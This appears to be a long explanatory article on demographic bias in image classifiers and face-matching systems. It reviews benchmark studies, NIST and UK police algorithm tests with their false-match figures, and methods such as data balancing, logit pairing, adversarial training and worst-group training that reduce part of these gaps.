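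Most of these results fit an explanation that combines scarce data with proxies for gender. Just as a classifier trained on CelebA can learn to treat gender as a sign of blond hair, one trained mostly on light-skinned women with long hair and make-up can learn to treat those last two features as signs of being female. It then fails more often on women who lack them, and in the parliamentary portraits, dark-skinned women had short hair more often than light-skinned women did. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend collecting more images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Neither team varied face shape by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

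### How test photographs can mislead an audit

Hair length differed between the groups in the *Gender Shades* test photographs, which complicated the results. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined the same kind of problem in four benchmarks used to test vision-language models, which process images and text together. The benchmarks, COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, contain everyday photographs with gender labels.

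Researchers trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from a single aspect of a photograph, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was 58% to 66% using the background with the person blacked out, and 56% to 68% using the colours in an 8 by 8 pixel thumbnail. Lighting gave little information except in PHASE, where accuracy reached 60%.

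The team then altered each aspect at three strengths, while trying to leave the person's apparent gender unchanged:

- **Colour and lighting.** They shifted hue or brightness by up to 10, 20 or 30 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
- **Objects.** They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects.
- **Background.** They blurred everything except the person, with a blur radius of 10, 25 or 40.

In a check with 200 strongly altered images, people's judgements of gender agreed with the original labels at least 99.5% of the time.

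For models that answer questions, Hirota and colleagues used 81 questions about personality, skills and suitable jobs, such as whether the person is selfish. The bias score is the difference in how often the model answers "yes":

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{man})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{woman}).$$

They reported the effect of an alteration as a percentage of the original gap:

$$\text{relative change}=100\times\left|\frac{\text{gap}_{\text{original}}-\text{gap}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{original}}}\right|.$$

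The table shows some of the results, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Alteration | Gap before | Gap after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | COCO-gender | Weak background blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | COCO-gender | Weak background blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| InternVL-2.5 | MIAP | 10% of objects hidden | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
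| Qwen2-VL | FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO-gender | Strong change in brightness | −3.69 | −3.62 | 2% |

The largest percentages seem dramatic partly because the original gaps were tiny. A 175% change here is 1.6 percentage points. The gaps are also averages over many questions, so a preference for men on one question can cancel a preference for women on another.

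The alterations also changed which models appeared least biased. On FACET, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from the smallest gap to the second largest. But the three smallest gaps had originally been 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, too close together for the ranking of these models to mean much.

Hirota and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image and can therefore be used to search for photographs. For a neutral search such as "a photo of a doctor", they measured how far the top 1,000 results were from equal numbers of women and men. For one version, hiding 10% of the objects changed this measure by 16.6% on average across the benchmarks, and weak blurring changed it by up to 43%.

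Altering a feature tended to have a larger effect when the feature revealed more about gender, with a correlation of 0.54 for the CLIP versions and 0.31 for the models that answer questions. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure responses to such features instead of gender bias. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because blurring or blacking out parts of an image may also confuse a model for reasons unrelated to gender. The experiment still shows that a small gap on one set of photographs is weak evidence about a model's bias. The team recommends publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to changes in these features.

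Backgrounds should affect tests on closely cropped faces less, since the images show little besides the person. Differences in hair, make-up and expression can still affect the results.

### FairFace, FACET and FHIBE

Researchers have since built benchmarks with more varied people and more detailed labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo designed FairFace to correct the shortage of non-white faces. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta, 2023) presents a benchmark for several vision tasks. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI, 2025) introduces FHIBE, in which everyone shown gave consent.

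| | FairFace | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 108,501 | About 32,000 | 10,318 |
| Gender label | Female or male, as others see the person | Stereotypically female, stereotypically male or outside the binary, as others see the person | Pronouns that the person reported, in six categories |
| Skin or ancestry | Seven race groups | Ten-step Monk skin tone scale | Reported ancestry and six skin types |
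| Age | Nine bands | Three bands | Reported age, from 18 to 75 |

Crowdworkers labeled the images in FairFace, and its creators rechecked those where a trained model's prediction differed from the label, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The survey in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) gives the original FairFace model's average gender accuracy as 94.4% on photographs from outside the dataset. The creators aimed for racial balance, but *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that the number of images varies by race and across the five age groups it used. Researchers still use FairFace. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses it to test which medical professions vision-language models associate with which faces.

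The FACET benchmark tests whether a model recognises people's roles, such as guitarist or doctor, equally well in different groups, so it does not measure gender classification directly. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone and could choose several shades, because lighting makes a single answer unreliable. Gustafson and colleagues found disparities between groups in how well models recognised people's roles, detected people and traced their outlines.

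The 1,981 people in FHIBE come from 81 countries and territories. They were paid and can withdraw their images at any time. Collecting the images cost almost $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The labels divide the people into 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type, with a median of nine images each, so results for many of these groups are uncertain.

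Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP's gender errors depended strongly on hair. The model often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". When a gender-neutral label was available, CLIP assigned it to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, used the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for those who use "he". CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results may not apply to newer models.

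Changing the prompt can make a model's error rates for men and women much less equal. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports pronoun errors by Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, on photographs from the VisoGender benchmark. Without examples in the prompt, the model made no errors on men and erred on 1.45% of women, probably a single photograph. With eight examples chosen by one method, the error rate for women rose to 26.7%, while the rate for men stayed at zero. Randomly chosen examples instead tended to increase errors on men.

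FACET and FHIBE can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same task. When Xiang and colleagues tested models that detect whole people, the models did better on lighter skin tones in FACET and on darker ones in FHIBE. When they limited the analysis of one detector to FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant. Hidden body parts probably caused much of the apparent effect of skin tone.

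### The objection to binary gender labels

Measuring a gender classifier's error rate requires a correct label for each face, but for some people neither "female" nor "male" is correct. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the binary labels in their audit fail to capture the complexity of gender or address transgender identities. They used these labels because the services they audited offered no others. The companies did not document whether their services were meant to identify gender identity or biological sex.

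A classifier that can only output "woman" or "man" is wrong every time for a person who is neither. If such people make up 1% of its users, its accuracy can still be 99%, and a comparison between women and men may show no disparity. More training photographs can't solve this, because the classifier has no correct label to give. It can also misgender a transgender woman or man whose appearance does not match what it has learned to associate with their gender.

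One response is to label gender only as onlookers perceive it, as Balakrishnan and colleagues and FACET do. Such labels help show whether a system treats people differently according to how they look. But a classifier can agree perfectly with onlookers and still misgender someone whom they also misjudge.

FHIBE's pronoun labels are reported by the people photographed, not guessed, so an audit can count an output as wrong when it conflicts with what the person reported. This is a better standard for the audit, but a photograph still doesn't show a person's pronouns.

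## Why face matching produces unequal false matches

With most face-matching algorithms, groups differ far more in false positives (false matches) than in false negatives (missed matches).

### From two faces to a match

A matching system gives two face embeddings *u* and *v* a similarity score *s*, often the same cosine that measures the similarity of words, and reports a match if

$$s(u,v)\ge T,$$

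where *T* is the threshold. In a database search, it compares one photograph with every stored photograph and returns the people whose scores reach the threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms that developers submit. Each developer chooses its own scale for scoring how similar two faces are, so a threshold of 0.8 for one algorithm may correspond to a threshold in the thousands for another. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a score is not the probability that two images show the same person.

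The neural network that produces the embeddings learns from photographs of many people, with several photographs of each person. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. The network therefore learns the details that distinguish the people in its training data.

### Why one threshold has unequal effects

In an invented example, the similarity scores of strangers follow a bell curve in two groups. The spread is the same, but strangers in group B look slightly more alike to the network:

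| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of two strangers | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance of the average from a threshold of 0.50 | 4 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| False matches | 1 in 31,600 comparisons | 1 in 741 comparisons |
| Searches of 1,000 strangers from the same group that return someone | 3.1% | 74% |

A shift of 0.10 in the average makes false matches about 43 times as common, because the threshold lies in the thin tail of the curve. Even a rate of 1 in 741 may seem harmless, but a search makes many comparisons, and each is another chance of a false match. Let *FMR*<sub>gh</sub> be the probability that a person from group *g* falsely matches a person from group *h*, and *n*<sub>h</sub> the number of people from *h* in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate for group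 *g* is

$$FPIR_g = 1-\prod_h (1-FMR_{gh})^{n_h}\approx\sum_h n_h\,FMR_{gh},$$

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small.

NIST illustrates the formula with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women in 1 of 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men in 1 of 10 million, and nobody matches the other sex. The approximate false positive rate per search is 20,000 × 0.00001 = 20% for women and 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.8% for men. The rate for women is 25 times as high, although they make up only a fifth of the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) points out that a group's total number of false positives also depends on how often the operator searches for its members.

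If few of the people in the training data come from a particular group, training includes few pairs of strangers from that group whose embeddings it can push apart. For example, hair and eye colour may help separate people in a mostly European dataset, but they hardly separate people in a group where nearly everyone has dark hair and brown eyes. The embeddings of strangers in that group then stay close together, so their similarity scores are higher.

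NIST's web page on group differences, *FRTE Demographics*, lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of shifted scores. Slides from 2022 by NIST's Patrick Grother give some support for this. Most algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian and African people, but some Chinese algorithms produced more for Europeans, as one would expect if their developers had trained them mainly on Chinese faces.

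The evidence is indirect because NIST compared finished algorithms and did not vary their training data. Scarcity also does not obviously explain why most algorithms falsely match women more often than men. NIST also attributes the gaps to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false match rates between groups.

Poor photo quality is a smaller cause of unequal false matches than of unequal errors in face detection. NIST finds large gaps between groups in false matches even with well-lit portraits taken from the front. Underexposed photographs of dark skin and photographs of very tall people taken from below mainly cause missed matches.

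Unequal false matches can arise without any spurious correlation between a group and a label. When a model trained on CelebA uses gender to predict blond hair, it relies on something that isn't part of the label's meaning. In face matching, sex and skin tone are relevant, since both are normally the same in two photographs of one person. A clear difference in either is good evidence against a match, but similarity is only weak evidence for one, because millions of strangers share the same sex and skin tone. The algorithm needs finer details to tell those strangers apart, and it can falsely match them when its embeddings capture too few of the details that vary within their group.

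### The test of the UK police algorithm

The Police National Database lets UK police search custody photographs for an unknown person, such as a suspect in a security-camera image. The Home Office commissioned a test of Cognitec's algorithm for these searches, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The photographs came from a 2022 collection and included formal portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies, generally of good quality. The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of gender and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White). The gaps by ethnicity and gender therefore can't be due to one group having more photographs in the database.

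In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a reference photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any person whom the system returned was a false positive. The table shows both results at five thresholds:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct identifications, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positives, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
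| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who are not in the database would return a candidate about 99 times per 1,000 searches for Black women, compared with 4 for Black men. The rate for White people of both genders was 0.4 per 1,000. The differences between Black women and Black men, and between White people and the other two ethnic groups, were statistically significant.

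The exact ratios are much less certain. The false positive rate for White people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer accounted for all of that group's false positives. The 9.9% rate for the 60 Black women in the test has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

Searches against some 30,000 photographs of Black women returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time. By NIST's approximation, that implies one false match in about 300,000 comparisons, which would be an excellent rate for unlocking a phone. The rate per search is much higher because each search compares a face with so many photographs.

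Age also made a significant difference at this threshold. The false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The laboratory had balanced the database by gender and ethnicity but not by age, and three-quarters of the people in it were about 40 or younger. Part of the age gap may therefore exist because the database contained more people with whom a young person could be falsely matched.

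Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in every group, but the system then missed 8.1% of the people who were in the database. It correctly identified 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people, and these differences were also significant. The disparity had moved from false matches to missed ones, an example of a wider conflict between fairness measures. Lost matches also hinder investigators, which led UK police to reverse an increase in the threshold.

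At a threshold of 0.85, the system found 97.4% of the people in the database and returned a false candidate in 0.2% of searches for people who were not in it. The laboratory judged the remaining gaps in false positives too small to be significant, although Black women still had the highest rate.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would help some groups more than others. Asian people had more false positives than White people at a threshold of 0.8 and more correct identifications at 0.9. This pattern is consistent with Asian people having higher scores overall, so raising the threshold for them alone could bring both rates closer to those of White people.

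Black women had far more false positives than White women and a slightly lower rate of correct identification (90.1% against 92.1%). Similarity scores for photos of different people and photos of the same person evidently lie closer together for Black women. Raising the threshold would therefore reduce their false matches but increase their missed matches. NIST notes that systems normally use one threshold for everyone because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

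### Who is harmed

In this kind of search, a false match harms someone already in the database, whose name appears on a list of possible suspects while the person in the submitted photograph remains unidentified. Most people falsely matched this way belong to the same group as the person in the photograph.

The mix of people whom the police search for therefore affects who appears on the list. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match the numbers of people arrested in England and Wales. It used the lenient threshold of 0.7 and looked only at the top candidate in searches for people who were not in the database:

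| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

With equal numbers of searches for every group, White men had made up only 4% of the false candidates and Black women 37%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the totals, but the table still shows the algorithm's bias. Relative to their share of arrests, Black women appeared as false candidates about 20 times as often as White men.

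These figures still assume a database with equal numbers from each group, but the real database has a different mix. If it contains relatively few Black women, they will appear less often than in the table.

Police can also search without a threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns only wrong people, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for all groups. With equal numbers of searches, Black women made up 20% of the top candidates and White men 13%, a more even distribution than with a threshold. However, a threshold reduces the number of false candidates in every group.

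At least one officer normally compares the photographs before a candidate becomes a suspect. The laboratory did not test how well officers do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people, that involved a false face match. It describes how people use these systems as a key part of such errors. Nine cases can't show how much unequal false match rates contributed, because the number of wrongful arrests in each group also depends on the number of searches for that group.

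### Two other algorithms tested on the same volunteers

In the same month, the National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a test of an algorithm from the company Idemia that the Home Office planned to use in a new matching service. The test used the same photographs and nearly the same database as the Cognitec test, so differences in the results come mainly from the algorithm.

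Without a threshold, the correct person was the top candidate in all 3,513 searches. The highest score for a stranger was 3,051, and the lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between these values gave perfect results for every group.

Gaps appeared only outside this range. At a lenient threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 5.0% overall, 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.5% for White people. The differences by ethnicity and gender were not significant, but the difference by age was. At a strict threshold of 7727, the algorithm correctly identified 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. It correctly identified Asian people significantly more often than the other two groups, and men significantly more often than women.

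The algorithm could still produce disparities in police use despite its perfect results. If none of 60 Black women has a false match, the true rate for Black women could still be as high as about 5%. Blurred or dark security camera images could also lower the scores for images of the same person, and an operator might then lower the threshold into the range where false matches occur.

The third algorithm, from the company Corsight, does live matching. It compares the faces of passers-by on video with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which the volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each.

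Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. At that threshold, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist, and the differences between groups were not significant. Recognition varied slightly more between filming days, from 84% to 93%, than between groups.

With a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, the same threshold produced seven false alerts. The differences between groups were again not significant, but seven alerts are too few to detect any but a very large gap. The alerts involved only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that the woman accounted for five of them.

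At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences by ethnicity and gender were significant. The false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women, 0.59% for Black men and zero for White people. At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts, but the system recognised only 83% of the people on the watchlist.

The false alert rate falls roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, and real watchlists have been much smaller than 180,000. For a list of 18,000, the laboratory expects a rate of 0.27% for Black women at a threshold of 50. That exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) that police guidance suggests, so the laboratory judged this setting inequitable. For a list of 1,800, the expected rate is 0.027%, and the laboratory judged the same threshold acceptable.

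Live matching mainly harms passers-by who are not on the watchlist, because an alert may lead an officer to stop them. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 people, the average false alert rate is about 1 in 5,700. An estimated 38,000 people passed the cameras on one of the filming days. If they had resembled the volunteers, the system would have produced about seven false alerts.

Comparing the three algorithms at their usual thresholds would mix up the size of the gap with how strict each setting is. The next table therefore uses thresholds at which they had similar overall false positive rates against about 180,000 photographs:

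| | Cognitec, 0.8 | Idemia, 2212 | Corsight, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| White people | 0.04% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No | Yes |

Black women had the highest false match rate with all three algorithms, but Idemia's gaps between groups were much smaller. Cognitec and Idemia processed the same photographs, so the faces and cameras evidently don't make a large gap unavoidable. The comparison with Corsight is rougher because it worked from video, and a threshold of 40 is well below the one police have used.

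The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant or have no real consequences for the people affected. The significance criterion is easier to meet in a small test, because differences are harder to detect with fewer volunteers. The laboratory's verdict on Idemia at the best thresholds is better supported than its verdict on Corsight at a threshold of 55, because Idemia's scores for pairs of different people were clearly separated from its scores for pairs of images of the same person.

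### NIST's results from 2019 to 2026

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The study used 18.27 million images of about 8.5 million people. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches often differed by factors below 3. With high-quality photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

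For database searches, NIST used 1.6 million US police photographs and found more false positives for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that not every algorithm showed this disparity, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. In NIST's news release, Grother stressed that a failed match when unlocking a phone is usually a small inconvenience, whereas a false positive in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

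Those figures are for algorithms that are now at least seven years old. NIST's explainer, last updated in December 2025, says leading algorithms are very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images, but generally still produce more false positives for Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young.

Some gaps remain extreme. For one algorithm that compares pairs of photographs, NIST reports a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Such rates come from comparing people of the same sex and a similar age and origin, which is harder than comparing random strangers, many of whom differ in obvious ways.

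In database searches, some algorithms produce far more unequal false matches than others. NIST searched border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people and set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned someone. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was above about 0.6%, three times the rate for East European women.

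The factor of 200 overstates how much worse the first algorithm is at telling East Asian women apart. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so each search for an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. Per comparison, the gap is still about 60-fold.

NIST describes a technique that might help keep the gaps between groups small, though it does not explain how the best algorithms do so. Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search. If a face resembles many strangers in the database, a high score for one of them is weaker evidence of a match, so the adjustment can lower that score. In the invented example, a score of 0.50 is 4 standard deviations above the average for strangers in group A, but only 3 above the average in group B. An algorithm that used this distance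 instead of the raw score would treat the groups more equally. NIST reports that some search algorithms stabilise their false positive rates, so results from pairwise tests don't always apply to searches.

Developers continue to submit new versions. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm was in the top tier for false-positive fairness in NIST's latest search test. This is the company's own description, but it is consistent with the UK results. Singal (2026) reports that demographic disparities persisted in NIST's pairwise results of September 2026.

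Operators benefit from better algorithms only after installing them. Grother's 2026 slides show broad and lasting gains in accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. NIST recommends that operators who don't know how their algorithm performs on different groups test it on their own system and set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

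## Why rebalancing and retraining remove only part of the gap

Developers can try to remove a disparity by changing the training data, the information the model can use, or the training objective. Each has reduced measured gaps, some by more than half. The remaining gap usually comes from cues developers did not identify, groups they did not label, or a conflict between two measures of fairness.

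### Balancing the data

In the worked example with groups A and B, every combination of group and label had the same number of examples, so the group was useless as a cue. Photographs contain many more cues. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested balancing on object recognition in COCO and activity recognition in imSitu, two collections of photographs.

They measured how much a model's output reveals about gender, which they call leakage. A second classifier sees only the output, such as scores for "plate" and "frisbee", and guesses whether the picture shows a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The true labels leak gender too, since some objects appear more often with women, so the researchers subtracted that part. They first added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the model:

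$$\Delta = \text{leakage of the model} - \text{leakage of equally accurate labels}.$$

A Δ above zero means the model's output reveals more about gender than the task accounts for. The table compares the original data with data in which each label appears about equally often with men and women. F1 is an accuracy score that combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

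| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Leakage of the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Leakage of the model | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Δ, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels, but Δ did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used unlabelled features. For example, the data may show equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking scenes, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. Children appear more often with women across all the pictures, so the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

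After balancing, the model's leakage on COCO fell from about 20 points above chance to 13, so the paper's conclusion that balancing makes no meaningful difference is too strong for that dataset. On imSitu, leakage hardly changed. The comparison may also overstate Δ, because the gender guesser received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no values for the true labels. Balancing COCO also meant discarding 73% of the images, which probably explains much of the 11-point fall in F1.

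Face datasets have the same problem with unlabelled differences. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appear larger, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Whether counts are equal also depends on how the categories are defined, for instance whether Chinese and Japanese people form one group or two. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that people within one category don't contribute equally to what a model learns, and proposes balancing by continuous scores instead of discrete ethnic labels.

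If photographs of a group are scarce, a developer can generate them. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that produces a face embedding for a requested age, race and gender, and a second that turns the embedding into a picture. The final dataset has about 150,000 images of 15,000 invented people. On a measure of how far a dataset's mix of ages, races and genders is from equal shares, where 0 means perfectly equal, the synthetic faces scored 0.048 and four collections of real photographs scored between 0.449 and 0.576. But as in COCO, balanced labels don't guarantee that a model trained on the images will treat the groups equally.

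When developers add generated faces, the shortage remains in the data used to train the generator. The generator learned from about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, and it tended to produce people who looked too much alike for combinations of age and race that were rare in that data. Karpukhin and colleagues removed many of these near-duplicates, but their filtering as a whole made the sizes of the age groups less balanced. The earlier review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic faces favoured Caucasian people whichever dataset the developers had used.

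### Swapping identity words during training

For text, a developer can turn the swapped-identity test into a training method. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They compared three repairs:

- **Augmentation** adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms exchanged and the labels unchanged.
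- **Blindness** replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder.
- **Logit pairing** keeps the terms but penalises the model when a swap changes its output.

With *g*(*x*) for the log-odds that the model assigns to comment *x*, and *x*′ for the same comment with another identity term, logit pairing minimises

$$\sum_x \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_x \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|.$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Garg and colleagues report that blindness and logit pairing addressed the disparity without harming accuracy. They don't report the same result for plain augmentation.

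Swapping identity words can equalize their association with toxicity without removing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose "gay" occurs in 600 toxic and 400 harmless comments, and "straight" in 50 toxic and 950 harmless ones. After augmentation, each word occurs in 650 toxic and 1,350 harmless comments, so 32.5% of the comments with either word are toxic. If only 10% of all comments are toxic, both words still predict toxicity, and the model may give "I am gay" and "I am straight" the same inflated score. A swapped-identity test would find no difference. Blindness has the same weakness, because 32.5% of the comments with the placeholder are also toxic. To remove the remaining association, a developer has to add harmless comments that mention identity, as Dixon and colleagues did.

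Swapping also depends on a list of terms. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity terms and kept 12 others for testing, because they worried the repair might work only for terms on the list. Unlisted words with similar embeddings may get some of the benefit, but this is not guaranteed, and no list contains every first name. Swapping words also cannot correct a bias against a dialect, because a dialect has no single term to exchange.

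Even when an identity term is on the list, other words in the sentence may reveal the group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where swapping only the first word leaves "church" or "temple" in place. Other pairs should get different toxicity scores. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" generally isn't, so forcing equal scores could lead the model to miss abuse. One version of logit pairing therefore penalized score differences only on harmless comments, where such cases should be rarer. The effects on errors within each group were mixed, and improving accuracy on harmless comments sometimes reduced accuracy on toxic ones.

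### Removing the attribute from the embeddings

Another approach tries to delete the sensitive attribute from the numbers that the model uses. For word embeddings, the usual method first finds a direction *d* of length 1 that separates words such as "he" and "she". It then subtracts each word's component along that direction:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot d)\,d.$$

After the removal, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he" along this direction. But "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", because the other few hundred numbers also reflect the contexts in which these words appear. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that these remaining neighbours reveal the attribute. They trained a classifier on 1,000 words that had leaned strongly male or female before the removal. It correctly predicted the former leaning of about 89% of the words it had not seen,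 compared with 98% using the original embeddings.

Wang and colleagues tried a stronger method on images, known as adversarial training. One network, the critic, learns to guess gender from the main model's internal features. The main model learns its task while making the critic's guesses worse, by minimising

$$\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{critic}}.$$

In COCO, this reduced Δ from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered F1 by 1.2 points. In imSitu, it reduced Δ from 20.5 to 6.6 and lowered F1 by 2.3 points. Using balanced data as well reduced Δ to 2.5 in COCO and 4.6 in imSitu, but F1 fell to 39.0 and 30.4, respectively. The reductions are large, but the figures are lower bounds on what can be inferred from the outputs, since a better guesser might infer more.

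Hiding the person worked less well. Blacking out the faces in COCO lowered Δ only to 9.3. Blacking out a box around each whole person lowered it to 5.3 but reduced F1 by 12 points, because the box often covered the objects too. A model can evidently infer a good deal about the person from the rest of the picture.

The same tests included the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017, which keeps a model's predictions close to the gender proportions in the training data. The correction did not reduce leakage; Δ was 12.9 before and 13.2 after.

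Deleting an attribute makes sense only when it is irrelevant to the task. A face matcher, for example, would lose accuracy if it could not use sex or skin tone.

### Training for the worst group

The repairs so far change what the model learns from. Group-robust training changes the objective. Instead of minimising the mean loss over all examples, it minimises the mean loss of whichever group is doing worst:

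$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\bar{\ell}_g(\theta).$$

The program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so the next updates mostly reduce that group's loss. In the worked example, this objective makes the model rely on the real cue instead of group membership, but lowers overall accuracy by three points.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed this objective in the paper that measured the failure on blond men in CelebA. On its own it hardly helped, because the network memorised the few blond men in the training data. Once they also limited the size of the model's parameters, the new objective raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%, and average accuracy was still 93.5%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank to about 7 points.

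In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed retraining only the network's final layer, which takes less computation. This layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes the earlier layers and retrains the final one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. If the network has learned features for both the bird and the background, retraining can shift weight from the background to the bird.

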